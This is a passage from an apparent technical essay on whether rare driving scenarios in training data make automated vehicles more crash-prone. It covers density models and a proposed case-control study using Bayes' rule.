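Training usually minimizes the average error over all the data. Suppose rare scenarios make up 0.03% of the data and have the same average error as the rest. Halving their error would lower the overall average by only 0.015%, so errors in these scenarios have little effect on training. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about driving systems trained to imitate expert drivers, which can generalize poorly to rare scenes.

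Waymo's experiment with rare vehicles is good evidence for this. When its researchers labelled more of the objects to which the flow gave low density, the detector got better at finding large vehicles. This is more convincing than a correlation, because they added the missing examples and the errors fell. *REDOUBT* supports the same conclusion, subject to the reservations about its mix of scenes.

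The argument depends on what is rare in the training data, which can differ greatly from what is rare on the road. A developer can collect or simulate thousands of encounters with wrong-way drivers, giving the system plenty of practice with an event that few cars will ever meet. A density fitted to natural traffic would still assign that event a low likelihood. The reverse happens when a company sends its cars to a new city where the local trams are common but absent from the training data. To find gaps in a system's experience, a tester should fit the density to the system's training data, preferably represented by the system's learned features.

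Scarce data make errors more likely but not more harmful. A car might mistake a parked carnival float for a building and still drive past it safely. It might also stop for an animal it has never seen before, because its emergency brake responds to any solid object ahead. An error is dangerous only when it changes what the car does and leaves too little time to recover.

### How to measure the link

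A study could start with real crashes and ask how many of them began in rare situations. Researchers would fit a density model to ordinary driving, set a threshold that 1% of ordinary scenes fall below, and then score the scenes that led to crashes. By Bayes' rule,

P(crash | rare) / P(crash) = P(rare | crash) / P(rare)

If 30% of the crashes began below the threshold, a rare scene would be 30 times as likely as an average one to end in a crash. With 200 crashes, the margin of error on that 30% would be about six percentage points at 95% confidence. This design needs far fewer recordings than waiting for crashes in a random sample of traffic. Medical researchers use a similar design to study rare diseases, comparing patients with healthy people.

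Such a result would be impressive, but 70% of the crashes would still have begun in ordinary scenes. And if an average scene has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a crash, a rare one would have a 30-in-a-million chance, so nearly all rare scenes would end without a crash.

The researchers would have to stop scoring a few seconds before each impact. Otherwise the skid would lower the likelihood, and the study would show only that crashes look unusual. They would also need to compare crashes with ordinary driving on similar roads, and repeat the analysis in several coordinate systems.

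An easier first step would be to use existing recordings. Deep-Flow and the risk filter of Puphal and colleagues both use the Waymo collection, and the risk values are available to other researchers. Scoring the same vehicles with both methods would show what share of high-risk vehicles have a low likelihood and what share of low-likelihood vehicles are at high risk. This would compare likelihood with a risk model's estimates rather than with crashes, but it would give counts for all four combinations of high or low likelihood and high or low risk, across millions of road users.

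Crashes by human drivers can't show whether rare situations are more dangerous for an automated system, because the system makes different mistakes. To find out, testers would have to sample scenes from every level of likelihood, run several planners through each scene in simulation, and record how often each planner crashes and how badly. They could then retrain one planner with more examples of the rare scenes. If it then crashed less often in those scenes, even though they were still just as rare on the road, scarce training data would have been part of the reason they were dangerous.
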